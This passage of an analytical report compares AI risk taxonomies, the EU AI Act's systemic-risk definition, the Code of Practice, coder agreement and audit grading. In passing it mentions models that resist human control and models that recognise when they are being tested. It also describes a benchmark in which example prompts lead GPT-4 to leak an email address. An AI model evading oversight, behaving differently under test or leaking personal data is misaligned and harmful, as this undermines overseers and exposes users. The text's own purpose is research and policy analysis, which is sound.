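AI could produce something similar. If ten investment funds rely on models trained on similar data, the funds may all sell the same company's shares on the same afternoon, and the price could collapse. As with the hiring tool that five employers shared, testing the models one at a time would not reveal the problem.

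Hacker and colleagues describe four levels at which AI can create such risks:

- **One model:** many products depend on the same model, so its errors appear in hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.
- **Several models:** models with similar data or designs fail together, like those of the ten funds.
- **A model and a platform:** a social network spreads what a model produces. Their example is Grok, a chatbot that made sexual images of people without their consent on a large scale on X.
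- **A model and an institution:** police might send patrols wherever a model predicts crime, although its predictions reflect past bias.

A developer can look for errors in its own model, but examining the model will not reveal how many other companies depend on it or how a platform will use its output.

Jobs are probably the clearest case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research with an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations, warns that tests of how well AI does real work may not reliably predict its effect on employment or wages. The same software that doubles what an accountant can do in a day could lead a firm to dismiss half its accountants, or lead clients to ask for twice as much work.

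The reviewed evidence on AI and employment is mixed, and no test of a model could have revealed this. Studies from Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, while other studies found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI.

These are good reasons for a separate category, but they do not show where it should begin. Hacker and colleagues suggest four criteria, none with a numerical threshold: how much damage to expect, whether it exceeds the sum of the harms to individuals, whether it might be irreversible, and whether it can spread unpredictably through connected systems. They also cite a worry that computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists could each use legitimate methods to identify systemic risks and still get incompatible answers.

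### Thirteen categories and fifty sources

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez et al., 2024) uses a rapid review of 86 documents to find out what academics mean by systemic risk, and identifies 13 categories. The team tested two sets of search terms and used the one that found more relevant documents. It returned 1,781 records, or 1,452 without duplicates. Three researchers independently screened all the titles and abstracts, then checked 112 documents thoroughly and kept 86.

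| Category | Main concern |
|---|---|
| Control | AI that acts against human interests |
| Democracy | Weaker democratic processes and less public trust |
| Discrimination | Bias and inequality on a large scale |
| Economy | Disrupted labour markets, financial instability, greater inequality |
| Environment | Climate change and pollution |
| Fundamental rights | Large-scale violations of rights and freedoms |
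| Governance | Failures of regulation and oversight |
| Harms to non-humans | Harm to animals, and AI that can suffer |
| Information | Large-scale influence on communication and on how people form beliefs |
| Irreversible change | Lasting damage to social structures, culture and relationships |
| Power | Military, economic or political power in few hands |
| Security | Cyberwarfare, arms races and geopolitical instability |
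| Warfare | AI's effects on nuclear, chemical, biological and radiological weapons |

Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of these risks. Some are features of AI systems, such as opacity or the ability to persuade, but many lie outside the systems, including competition between countries, regulation that lags behind the technology, and the difficulty of noticing harm that builds up over years. Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks seldom have a single source and usually resemble climate change more than a sudden accident. This supports the case for a separate category, since a company that audited only its own product would miss many of the sources.

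The taxonomy is a first version, and its categories overlap. Large-scale discrimination would also violate fundamental rights, and "irreversible change" describes how long a harm lasts, while most of the other headings name what is harmed. The 50 listed sources also overlap, since they include both the "ability to persuade" and the "widespread use of persuasion tools". Many of the 86 documents had not been peer reviewed, and Uuk and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether any of the risks is plausible. The taxonomy is therefore better evidence of what academics worry about than of what is likely to happen.

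Uuk and colleagues say they follow the EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk, but they interpret it as covering large-scale risks to society, which is broader than the legal definition. The sources of risk they list include advertising-driven business models and AI's energy use, neither of which requires an especially advanced model.

### The definition in EU law

Article 3(65) of the AI Act uses the term only for general-purpose AI, which the Act regulates separately from its risk tiers for other systems. The definition has three elements:

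- **Capability:** the risk is specific to the *high-impact capabilities* of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- **Impact:** it significantly affects the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
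- **Spread:** it can propagate at scale across the value chain, for example from a model to the products that other companies build with it.

Testing every model for high-impact capabilities would take a lot of work, so the Act uses training compute as a shortcut. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online edition of the classification rules as of July 2026, presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as multiplying two numbers). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 317 years to reach this threshold, and 10,000 such chips would need about 12 days. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

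The number of calculations is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it early, but it is a crude guide to danger. Hacker and colleagues point out that a small model embedded in critical infrastructure could do more damage than a huge one that society hardly uses. Lawmakers expected the threshold to become outdated quickly. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the rule, describes it as an initial threshold, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware become more efficient.

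On a narrow reading, a risk is "specific" to a model's capabilities only if those capabilities increase it. If an older model would help 1 in 1,000 would-be attackers build a biological weapon and a new model would help 10 in 1,000, the increase comes from the new model's capabilities, so the risk can count as systemic. But if both models are equally biased against women, the bias is not systemic in this sense, even if it affects millions of applicants. Hacker and colleagues would prefer a broader reading but conclude that this one best fits the Act and its official guidance.

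They consider it a conceptual error that a risk can stop being systemic when a rival releases a better model, even though the older model is just as dangerous and has just as many users. They also object to the test of market impact, because discrimination and false information can damage a society without much effect on trade. They suggest interpreting the EU market as a legal order that includes fundamental rights, so that a serious threat to those rights would also count as an effect on the market.

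### What the Code of Practice requires

Companies with models above the threshold need to know which risks to look for. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), gives them a voluntary way to meet the Act's obligations. Every signatory with such a model has to assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes it much easier to obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
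- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for instance on power grids.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

Signatories also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. They begin with five broad types of risk, to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and list the risks that their model might pose. The Code gives examples, including discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, threats to economic security and concentration of power. Signatories also have to consider what they know about similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. They then examine the nature and sources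 of each risk and decide which ones are systemic. For those risks, as for the four specified ones, they develop scenarios, run evaluations, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

To count as systemic, a risk that a company finds in this way has to meet the legal definition. Six other characteristics can support classifying it as systemic: it grows with the model's capabilities, it grows with the model's reach, it can materialise quickly, it can trigger other risks, it is hard to reverse, and a few people or events can cause disproportionate damage.

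Concentration of power shows how this might work. It would probably grow with a model's reach and be hard to reverse, but it would tend to happen slowly. The company would also have to decide whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. It could argue, perhaps sincerely, that its power comes from its data centres and customer contracts rather than from those capabilities. The company whose power is in question would then have taken the risk off the list itself.

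The drafters could have chosen other categories under the Act. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which asked participants about ways to reduce such risks, divided the Act's examples into four different categories: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, serious risks to public health and safety (including biological weapons), and harmful bias and discrimination. Unlike the drafters' four, these include discrimination and have no separate category for loss of control.

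### Three risks in four schemes

The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic" in yet another way. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied it to broader risks to society from deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models", and noted that EU law uses the term differently. Bengio and colleagues kept the category in the 2026 edition, alongside two others:

- **Malicious use:** criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
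- **Malfunctions:** unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks:** effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which is people's ability to form their own judgements and act on them.

These categories depend on how harm arises rather than on how large it is. An engineered pandemic could kill millions, but it belongs under malicious use because somebody has to start it on purpose. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, even if nobody intends harm and nothing malfunctions. For example, one study found that doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI after several months of working with it.

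The table compares how the schemes classify three risks.

| | Job loss | Loss of control | Biological weapon made with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues | Systemic (economy) | Systemic (control) | Systemic (warfare) |
| EU AI Act | Systemic only if specific to the most advanced capabilities | Systemic if it meets the definition; named in the recitals | Systemic if it meets the definition; named in the recitals |
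| Code of Practice | Not specified, but a company could identify it | Systemic | Systemic |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Systemic | Malfunction | Malicious use |

The Code requires companies to treat loss of control and biological weapons as systemic but leaves job loss to their judgement. Of these three risks, the Report treats only job loss as systemic. The difference probably arises because the Code had to follow a legal definition and the Report did not. It is unlikely to reflect a deep disagreement about which risks matter, since the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired both the Report and one of the working groups behind the Code.

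Like the Report, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates systemic risks from misuse, which includes biological weapons, and from misalignment, where an AI system pursues the wrong goals. It divides systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones, and counts mass unemployment and the concentration of power as accumulative.

### Should the list be short?

The Code's list changed repeatedly as its drafters consulted nearly 1,000 participants. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a European Policy Centre policy brief, describes the changes. The first draft named six systemic risks. The second divided risks into two tiers and placed fundamental rights among "additional risks for consideration". The third, in March 2025, made the lower tier sound even more optional. It also moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one, according to Tech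 Policy Press' *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, which left the four risks that are in the Code today.

The Code's chairs and vice-chairs defended a narrow scope when the final version came out in July 2025. In their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition. They wrote the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to clarify that the obligations cover only risks specific to the frontier.

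The workload is a serious argument for this position. If a company develops three scenarios for each risk, four risks require 12 scenarios and 20 risks require 60, each with its own evidence and possibly its own safeguards. A company with a fixed budget would have to examine each one less carefully. Torchio and Goodger accept that an overly broad definition could burden developers and hold back even low-risk models. Bengio gives a similar reason for narrowing the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, which no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable for risks at the frontier, where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, such as a United Nations scientific panel, can cover the rest.

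Critics of the third draft thought it had dropped things the Act explicitly protects. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the Center for Democracy & Technology, points out that the Act's recitals name both discrimination and harm to privacy. In April 2025 a group of civil society organisations and researchers sent the Commission a letter, the 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), which answers three arguments for the draft:

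- **Compliance is easier if the Code resembles the safety frameworks that companies already use.** The signatories reply that all but one of the frameworks cited by the drafters fail to deal meaningfully with human rights and child sexual abuse material.
- **Risks to rights arise mainly in finished products, so the companies that build those products should deal with them.** The signatories reply that the Act makes model developers responsible for systemic risks throughout a model's life, whatever duties other companies have. They add that choices made in training a model can create risks to rights.
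- **Systemic risks have to result from high-impact capabilities.** The signatories reject this reading and cite a letter from the legislators who negotiated the Act.

The letter also predicted that companies would choose their risks instead of investigating them, and that outside assessors would then examine only those risks. The final Code partly met this objection by dropping the optional tier and committing companies to search for further risks. Torchio and Goodger welcome the change but still think the list of four specified risks may be too short, and they want discrimination added at the next review, due by 2027. Hacker and colleagues are more sceptical. They think the Code clearly focuses on those four risks, and they doubt that companies will reliably consider discrimination, false information or the environment.

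Ease of assessment does not fully explain the choice of the four, because loss of control is very hard to assess. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still can't say at what point a model becomes likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory safeguards, and that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Testing a model for bias with paired résumés is easy by comparison. The better argument for including loss of control and leaving out discrimination is that a loss of control could be catastrophic and might depend on capabilities that only the newest models have. Someone can accept this argument and still object to the label, since a company that reads that its model has "no unacceptable systemic risks" may think it has checked for large-scale discrimination.

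Hacker and colleagues suggest separating two questions that the Act combines: what counts as a systemic risk, and which companies must address it. Lawmakers could define the risk broadly and still limit the duties to large companies or to models above a computing threshold. This would remove the odd result that a risk becomes less systemic when a competitor makes progress. It would not reduce the work for companies still covered, so it only partly answers the case for a short list.

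Concentrated power is a harder case than discrimination because no company can see all of it. Suppose three AI companies each supply a third of a country's ministries, hospitals and banks. Each could truthfully report that it has no monopoly, yet the country would depend on the three of them for most of its important decisions. Noticing this would take someone with information about all three. Finance has supervisors for such problems. Hacker and colleagues cite research that contrasts these supervisors' fairly explicit mandates and indicators with the vaguer rules for AI. A short list of risks for companies therefore seems reasonable if a public body watches for the slower risks, but the Code does not create such a body.

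Slow harms may also make sudden ones more likely. Bengio and colleagues describe a concern that people who rely heavily on AI could lose the skills they need to oversee it in critical sectors. Evidence for such effects across a whole society is still speculative. But if the concern is justified, a company could test its model thoroughly for loss of control and still overlook a gradual decline in the skills of the people meant to control it.

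## How far the taxonomies disagree, and what that does to testing and audits

A company can overlook a risk because the taxonomy it uses leaves it out. How often this happens depends on whether taxonomies differ in substance or only in wording. A glossary would be enough to reconcile two taxonomies that use different names for the same risks. But companies that follow different taxonomies will test different things if one includes risks that the other omits, or if the two divide risks so differently that a test designed for one's categories doesn't fit the other's.

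### How much each framework covers

The MIT review by Slattery and colleagues is the best source on coverage because it sorts risks from many frameworks into the same 24 subdomains. The average framework covers 8 of them, with a range from 1 to 20. The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues covers the most.

Low coverage doesn't always mean disagreement. A 2025 report by Hammond and colleagues, which has a count of 1, is about what can go wrong when AI systems interact with one another, so plagiarism is outside its scope. Only 7% of the frameworks include these multi-agent risks, and all five that do date from 2024 or 2025, so many of the others may have come too early. Timing is a poorer explanation for why only two frameworks (3%) include the welfare of AI systems, because one of them is from 2016. Many authors probably doubt that AI systems can suffer, or don't think the question belongs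 in a list of risks.

Disagreement can also be measured by counting the subdomains two frameworks share. If each covered 8 of the 24 at random, they would share 8 × 8/24, or about 2.7, on average. Real frameworks share more because some subdomains are more popular than others. Unfair discrimination appears in 63% of frameworks, so two frameworks drawn at random from the review would both include it about 40% of the time (0.63 × 0.63). They would both include AI welfare only about once in a thousand draws. Adding up these chances for all 24 subdomains gives an average overlap of about 3.5.

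The frameworks agree less than this suggests. The review's percentages imply that each framework covers 8.4 subdomains on average, which raises the overlap expected by chance to about 3.0 subdomains. The authors' shared preferences therefore add only about half a subdomain, and some of that comes from closely related papers by the same people.

Frameworks overlap more when compared by the seven broad domains. The same calculation gives 3.2 shared domains out of an average of 4.6, or about two-thirds, compared with about two-fifths for subdomains. Most of the domain overlap would arise by chance, since there are only seven domains. The difference between domains and subdomains matters to testers because two frameworks can both have a heading for misuse while one covers scams and the other covers weapons.

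Some pairs of taxonomies disagree much more than others. The table below uses the MIT team's coding to compare five frameworks. Two have not been mentioned yet: NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI, which has 12 risk areas, and an early version of a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. AIR 2024 is the scheme with 314 risk types, which Zeng and colleagues drew from government regulations and company policies.

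| Pair | Subdomains covered | Shared | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's profile and IBM's Atlas | 10 and 16 | 9 | 6.7 |
| NIST's profile and AIR 2024 | 10 and 11 | 6 | 4.6 |
| AIR 2024 and MLCommons | 11 and 6 | 3 | 2.8 |
| NIST's profile and Uuk and colleagues | 10 and 18 | 6 | 7.5 |

NIST and IBM largely agree, perhaps because both write for organisations that build or buy AI products. NIST's list shares fewer subdomains with the list by Uuk and colleagues than two random lists of the same lengths would. This may be because NIST's list is about generative AI, while the other is about risks to society as a whole.

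These counts are approximate because a single member of the MIT team coded each risk, consulting the others where necessary. In the team's coding, IBM's Atlas covers every subdomain in NIST's profile except cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, yet Bagehorn and colleagues list "dangerous use" among the Atlas's risks. The coding also omits loss of privacy for Steimers and Schneider, although privacy is one of their eight sources of risk. The team assigned some risks only to a broad domain, which may explain such gaps.

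### Whether the gaps matter

Gaps in coverage are more worrying when the missing risks are severe. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey in which 272 experts judged the same 24 risks. The table shows the five risks that the experts thought likely to cause the most severe harm by 2030, and the share of frameworks in the MIT review that include each one.

| Risk | Share of frameworks |
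|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% |
| Centralised power | 41% |
| False or misleading information | 37% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% |

Only the first of the five appears in more than half of the frameworks. Such forecasts are uncertain, and other experts might have chosen a different five. Still, a company that picked a framework at random would have about a one-in-five chance of finding a heading for developers racing each other at the expense of safety.

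Companies' public statements have similar gaps. Saeri and colleagues searched documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of the 24 risks. Five risks made up more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity. Almost no company mentioned centralised power, competitive dynamics or dangerous capabilities. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged that AI might pursue goals that conflict with people's. Companies may manage risks that they don't discuss in public, so this is weak evidence about what they test. It also doesn't show that taxonomies caused these gaps, since companies have their own reasons for not advertising some risks.

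A more direct way to test whether groups disagree in substance or only in wording is to translate their concerns into the same vocabulary. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) did this in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, using nearly 460,000 model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models on Hugging Face. Most cards had no section on risks, and 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. Rao and colleagues extracted 2,863 distinct risks, used a language model to sort them into the MIT domains, and compared them with the risks that researchers describe and with reported incidents.

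The differences remained, with developers writing mostly about technical problems such as bias and the limits of their models, and researchers paying more attention to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency. Neither group said much about malicious use and misinformation, which made up the largest share of incidents. So at least part of the disagreement is about substance, because people in different jobs notice different risks. The incidents aren't a neutral standard either, because harms that are easy to see get more news coverage.

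### Two risks followed across the schemes

Two frameworks can cover the same subdomain but describe different risks. For example, Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a category for worse outcomes among protected groups, such as when a hiring tool marks women down. They looked for equivalents and found ten entries in eight frameworks, but none matched exactly.

| Framework | Nearest entry | What the entry is |
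|---|---|---|
| MIT | Unfair discrimination; unequal performance across groups | Two harms |
| NIST's 2023 framework | Harmful bias | Part of a quality the system should have |
| NIST's generative AI profile | Harmful bias and homogenisation | A broader area of risk |
| EU AI Act | Article 10; Article 5(1)(c) | A duty to govern data properly; a ban on social scoring |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard | Impact assessment | A task for the organisation |
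| W3C's Data Privacy Vocabulary | Discrimination | A term for describing legal compliance |
| AIR 2024 | Discrimination on protected grounds | A type of risk named in laws and company policies |
| IBM's Atlas | Unfair output | A risk in what the model produces |

Galdon Clavell and colleagues call nine of these close matches and one broader. They claim no exact matches, partly because a harm and an activity are different kinds of thing. This difference matters in practice. One employer could carry out an impact assessment, another check its training data, and a third compare how often its tool selects men and women. All three could report that they had dealt with discrimination, but only the third would know whether the tool was treating women worse.

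Some of the matches also seem generous. The ban on social scoring covers systems that rate people on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and then treat them unfairly. A hiring tool could be very unfair to women without breaking this ban. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the ban as narrower than the Act's general duty on bias, yet they list both as close matches.

Leaks of personal information are easier to match across frameworks. Eticas lists exact matches for them in AIUC-1, the MIT taxonomy, AIR 2024 and IBM's Atlas. The match with the MIT taxonomy is doubtful, because its subdomain also covers the loss of trade secrets and models that correctly guess private facts nobody gave them. But all four frameworks share the same central case, in which a model reveals someone's personal data. Narrow technical risks may be easier to match because people can point to the behaviour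 they mean.

The taxonomies also disagree about where to put hallucination, in which a language model presents something false as fact, such as a court case that never took place. IBM has apparently reclassified it. In the February 2025 version of the Atlas, Bagehorn and colleagues put it under robustness, but a shorter, undated version, which appears to be older, has it under value alignment, next to toxic output. NIST's profile calls it "confabulation" and makes it a separate risk area. The MIT taxonomy has a subdomain for false or misleading information within its misinformation domain. OWASP's list of security weaknesses treats hallucination as a cause of misinformation and links it to users' over-reliance.

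All these frameworks mean roughly the same behaviour, so this looks like a disagreement about words. But a heading can influence which test people choose. Suppose a model cites 100 court cases and 5 of them don't exist:

- **Robustness:** a tester might rephrase each question and count how often the answer changes. A model that invents the same five cases every time would pass.
- **Misinformation:** a tester might look up every case in court records and report an error rate of 5%.
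- **Over-reliance:** a tester might give the answers to lawyers and see what they submit to a court. If the lawyers catch four of the invented cases, only one gets through.

The three results, 0%, 5% and 1%, are all correct, but they measure different things. A buyer who read only that the model had "passed tests for hallucination" would not know what the tester had measured. The tester can easily fix this by describing the test. But with the ten entries on unequal outcomes, the people concerned may have different duties, and a better description would not change that.

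### Do people sort the same risks alike?

A shared taxonomy would be of limited use if people put the same case in different categories. The simplest measure of consistency is how often they agree, but some agreement happens by chance.

For example, two coders might sort 100 incidents into discrimination, privacy and misinformation, and agree on 70. The first coder puts 60% under discrimination and 20% under each of the others. The second uses 50%, 25% and 25%. If they both gave out labels at random in these proportions, they would agree on discrimination 30% of the time (0.6 × 0.5) and on each of the others 5% of the time (0.2 × 0.25), making 40% in total. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

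kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.7 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.5

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The correction matters most for rare categories. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies responses to AI incidents rather than risks, two annotators labelled 300 records. They agreed on 97% of the records about whether a court or the police had intervened, and on the same share about whether the response included protections against conflicts of interest. Kappa was 0.91 for the first category but 0.17 for the second, because the second label was so rare that almost all the agreement came from leaving it off. Neither annotator applied it to 290 of the records, both applied it to one, and they disagreed on the other nine. Coders would probably have the same trouble with a category such as AI welfare,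 even if it were clearly defined.

Coders agree only moderately, for the most part, when they classify risks and harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, a study of incidents involving children, reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for how the system failed. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. The coders found it especially hard to tell improper use from malicious use.

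One of their cases shows how much judgement coding can require. In 2025 a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a loss of rights and freedoms because the student was not physically injured. Another coder might reasonably have chosen physical safety because of the danger from armed police.

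In that study, harms were easier to classify than failures, but *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), which presents a taxonomy of AI security incidents, found nearly the opposite. Three of its authors labelled five incidents, and their agreement ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. They disagreed most about harm, apparently because two of them had much less background in it than the third. Five incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, but the labellers' experience may matter more than whether they are classifying harms or causes.

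The team behind the CSET harm taxonomy repeatedly revised its definitions, examples and questions. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, this reduced the variation between annotators but did not eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experiences to the task.

The MIT team has not tested its taxonomy with outside coders, but outsiders use it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), for instance, manually sorted 300 harmful effects reported in the news into the seven domains. In the closest thing to an independent test, Rao and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o classify the risks in the repository, and its classifications matched the MIT team's 83% of the time. If the model used each domain about as often as the MIT team did, the two would agree about 17% of the time by chance, so kappa would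 be roughly 0.8.

This is a good result, but it shows that a machine can imitate one team's decisions, not that two people would decide alike. It also covers only the seven domains, and the 24 subdomains are probably harder. Rao and colleagues concluded that many of the mismatches were not really errors, because the categories overlap. One example was the risk of someone using an ideal system for a purpose its creators never intended. The MIT team had put this under system safety, and GPT-4o put it under malicious use.

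Most of the coders in these studies also helped design the categories they used, so outside coders would probably agree less. Disagreement between coders makes it harder to follow trends. Suppose a regulator records 30 incidents of malicious use out of 100 one year and 36 out of 100 the next. The whole increase could come from a new coder who joined in the second year and counted six borderline cases of improper use as malicious.

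### How categories affect a benchmark's scores

People who build safety benchmarks have to decide which harms to test and how finely to divide them. AIR-Bench tests whether a model behaves safely across the 314 risk types in AIR 2024, while AILuminate, the current benchmark from MLCommons, has only 12 hazard categories, such as violent crimes, hate and privacy.

AIR 2024 and the early MLCommons benchmark also differ in what they include. In the MIT coding, they share three subdomains: toxic content, large-scale disinformation and surveillance, and cyberattacks and weapons. AIR 2024 also covers over-reliance and competitive dynamics, while the MLCommons benchmark covers false information and the devaluation of human effort, which includes copying people's creative work. Comparing subdomains probably exaggerates the difference, since the two share four of the seven broad domains, including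 privacy.

The number of categories can affect a model's score even if two benchmarks cover the same harms. Suppose testers measure how often two models refuse dangerous requests, and each category counts equally in the average. The first benchmark has one category each for weapons, hate and privacy. The second splits weapons into chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and each model refuses requests about all four equally often. Weapons then make up two-thirds of the average on the second benchmark, compared with one-third on the first.

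| | Weapons | Hate | Privacy | Average with 3 categories | Average with 6 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 90% | 70% | 86% | 92% |
| Model B | 85% | 88% | 95% | 89% | 87% |

Model B scores higher on the first benchmark and model A on the second, although neither model's behaviour has changed. Splitting a category gave weapons two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third. A designer might do this on purpose because weapons are more dangerous, but it can also happen by accident if the laws and company policies that AIR 2024 is based on have more words for some harms than for others.

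The example's figures are invented, and real rankings may be more stable. A developer that carefully trains a model to refuse one kind of request is likely to do the same for others, in which case the same models would rank highest whatever the categories. Publishing each category's score alongside the average would let readers apply their own weights.

A more basic limit of these benchmarks is that they test only models. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* reports that harm to children coincided most often with misuse, poor governance and problems in how organisations deployed systems, rather than with defects in models. At the school near Baltimore, the detector's fairly ordinary mistake became serious because no person checked the alert before armed police responded. Testing the detector alone would not have shown that this check was missing.

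Another case concerns a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. The researchers point out that a series of replies can lead to harm even if no single reply crosses a safety threshold, so a benchmark that scores replies one at a time can miss the danger. Testers would have to evaluate whole conversations, which they are more likely to do if their taxonomy has a category for emotional dependence.

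### From a category to a grade

Choosing a category is the first step in an audit. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show the remaining steps for leaks of personal data, using published results from the public benchmark DecodingTrust for the March 2023 version of GPT-4.

In this test, someone includes an email address in the text they give the model, and the tester counts how often the model later reveals it. The first prompt doesn't encourage the model to reveal the address, the second includes one example of the model giving an address away, and the third includes three. Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5.

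| Examples of leaking in the prompt | Disclosure rate | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

The grade runs from A to E and depends on the worst severity, so the model gets an E. Eticas also marks the problem as "systemic" because at least two of the checks reached severity 3.

An average would hide most of this. The mean disclosure rate is 45%, below the 60% at which Eticas assigns severity 5, so the model would have avoided an E. More importantly, readers would not learn that the model never disclosed the address until someone showed it an example of leaking, and then disclosed it about half the time. A company whose customers can write whatever they like in a prompt needs to know this. For the same reason, Eticas calculates a separate rate for each type of personal data. If a model leaked 80% of email addresses but no phone numbers or home addresses,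 a combined rate of about 27% would greatly understate the risk to email addresses.

The example also shows how a category can change a grade. Eticas sets the threshold for severity 5 at 60% for data a user has entered, but at 30% for data the model memorised in training. A leak rate of 45% would therefore earn an E for memorised data but not for user-entered data. An auditor who confused the two categories could report the wrong grade even if the measured rate was correct.

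This is better treated as a demonstration of a method than as a finding about AI today, for several reasons. The model is from 2023 and several generations old. Eticas graded benchmark results instead of auditing a product in use. It calls the thresholds a first attempt that it expects to refine, and keeps those for most other risks private, so outsiders can't check whether they are consistent. The firm also sells audits and would benefit if customers adopted its method.

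Using the worst result has a drawback too, because the grade then depends on how many attacks the auditor tries. An auditor who tried only the first test would have found no leaks and given a much better grade, while trying more attacks could lower the grade but not raise it. Two auditors could therefore apply the same category and thresholds to the same model and still reach very different grades. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that audits based on their taxonomy are comparable "at the conceptual level" even if the tests differ. That is true, but a customer choosing between two products usually wants to compare results, which would require the auditors to agree on the tests as well.

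### Is naming or measuring the harder part?

Galdon Clavell and colleagues conclude that naming a risk is the easy part of an audit, and that turning the name into a test, a measurement and a defensible grade is hard. Their own example supports this. Seven frameworks list leaks of personal data, and four of their entries supposedly match exactly, but this agreement did not determine whether the answer was 0% or 84%.

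*Farsight* (2024) describes a tool that helps developers think about possible harms while designing an application. To evaluate it, researchers collected 895 distinct harms and had three people rate each one for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. Agreement was barely better than chance, with an average kappa of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. The raters were judging the same harms, so the disagreement did not come from using different names. Predicting the harms of an unfinished application is harder than grading test results, but any audit that estimates severity without test results may have a similar problem.

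The claim is less convincing for risks that most frameworks leave out. About 93% of the frameworks in the MIT review have no entry for collusion between AI agents, and people who work from such a list are unlikely to design a test for it. Naming a risk can also be useful before anyone has a test for it. Eticas, for example, lists leaks between customers but does not yet test for them.

Naming the problem is also harder to separate from measuring it for discrimination than for leaks. Calling the problem "unequal selection rates" implies a different measurement from calling it "inadequate impact assessment." Even if every auditor could measure both perfectly, people would still disagree about whether employers owe applicants equal selection rates or an adequate impact assessment.

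Eticas gives away much of its list of names and sells the measurement, so it has a commercial reason to treat measurement as the valuable part. That view still seems right for leaks and other narrow technical risks, where more work on definitions would add little. A customer comparing two audits of such risks should probably worry less about whether they use the same taxonomy than about which attacks the auditors tried and what failure rate they would accept.

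## What the inconsistency means for regulation

The choice of category can change a grade in an audit or decide whether a company has any legal duties. Companies that work on AI risk in several countries often deal with three instruments: the EU's AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. All three promote trustworthy AI, but they classify different things, so a company can get three different answers about one product.

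### Uses, risks and organisations

The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and places most of its duties on a high-risk tier. A third tier, which includes chatbots, carries transparency duties, and the Act leaves everything else largely unregulated.

Under the Act, AI can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs outside assessment under EU law, or because of its purpose. Annex III lists eight sensitive areas, including biometrics, education, employment and essential services, and names particular purposes within them. According to *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, using AI in one of these areas for a named purpose makes it high-risk, without any measurement beforehand.

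Under NIST's voluntary framework, organisations assess the risks themselves. They assign responsibility for AI risk ("govern"), work out what could go wrong in a particular setting ("map"), test and track those risks ("measure") and decide what to do about them ("manage"). The framework has no list of high-risk uses.

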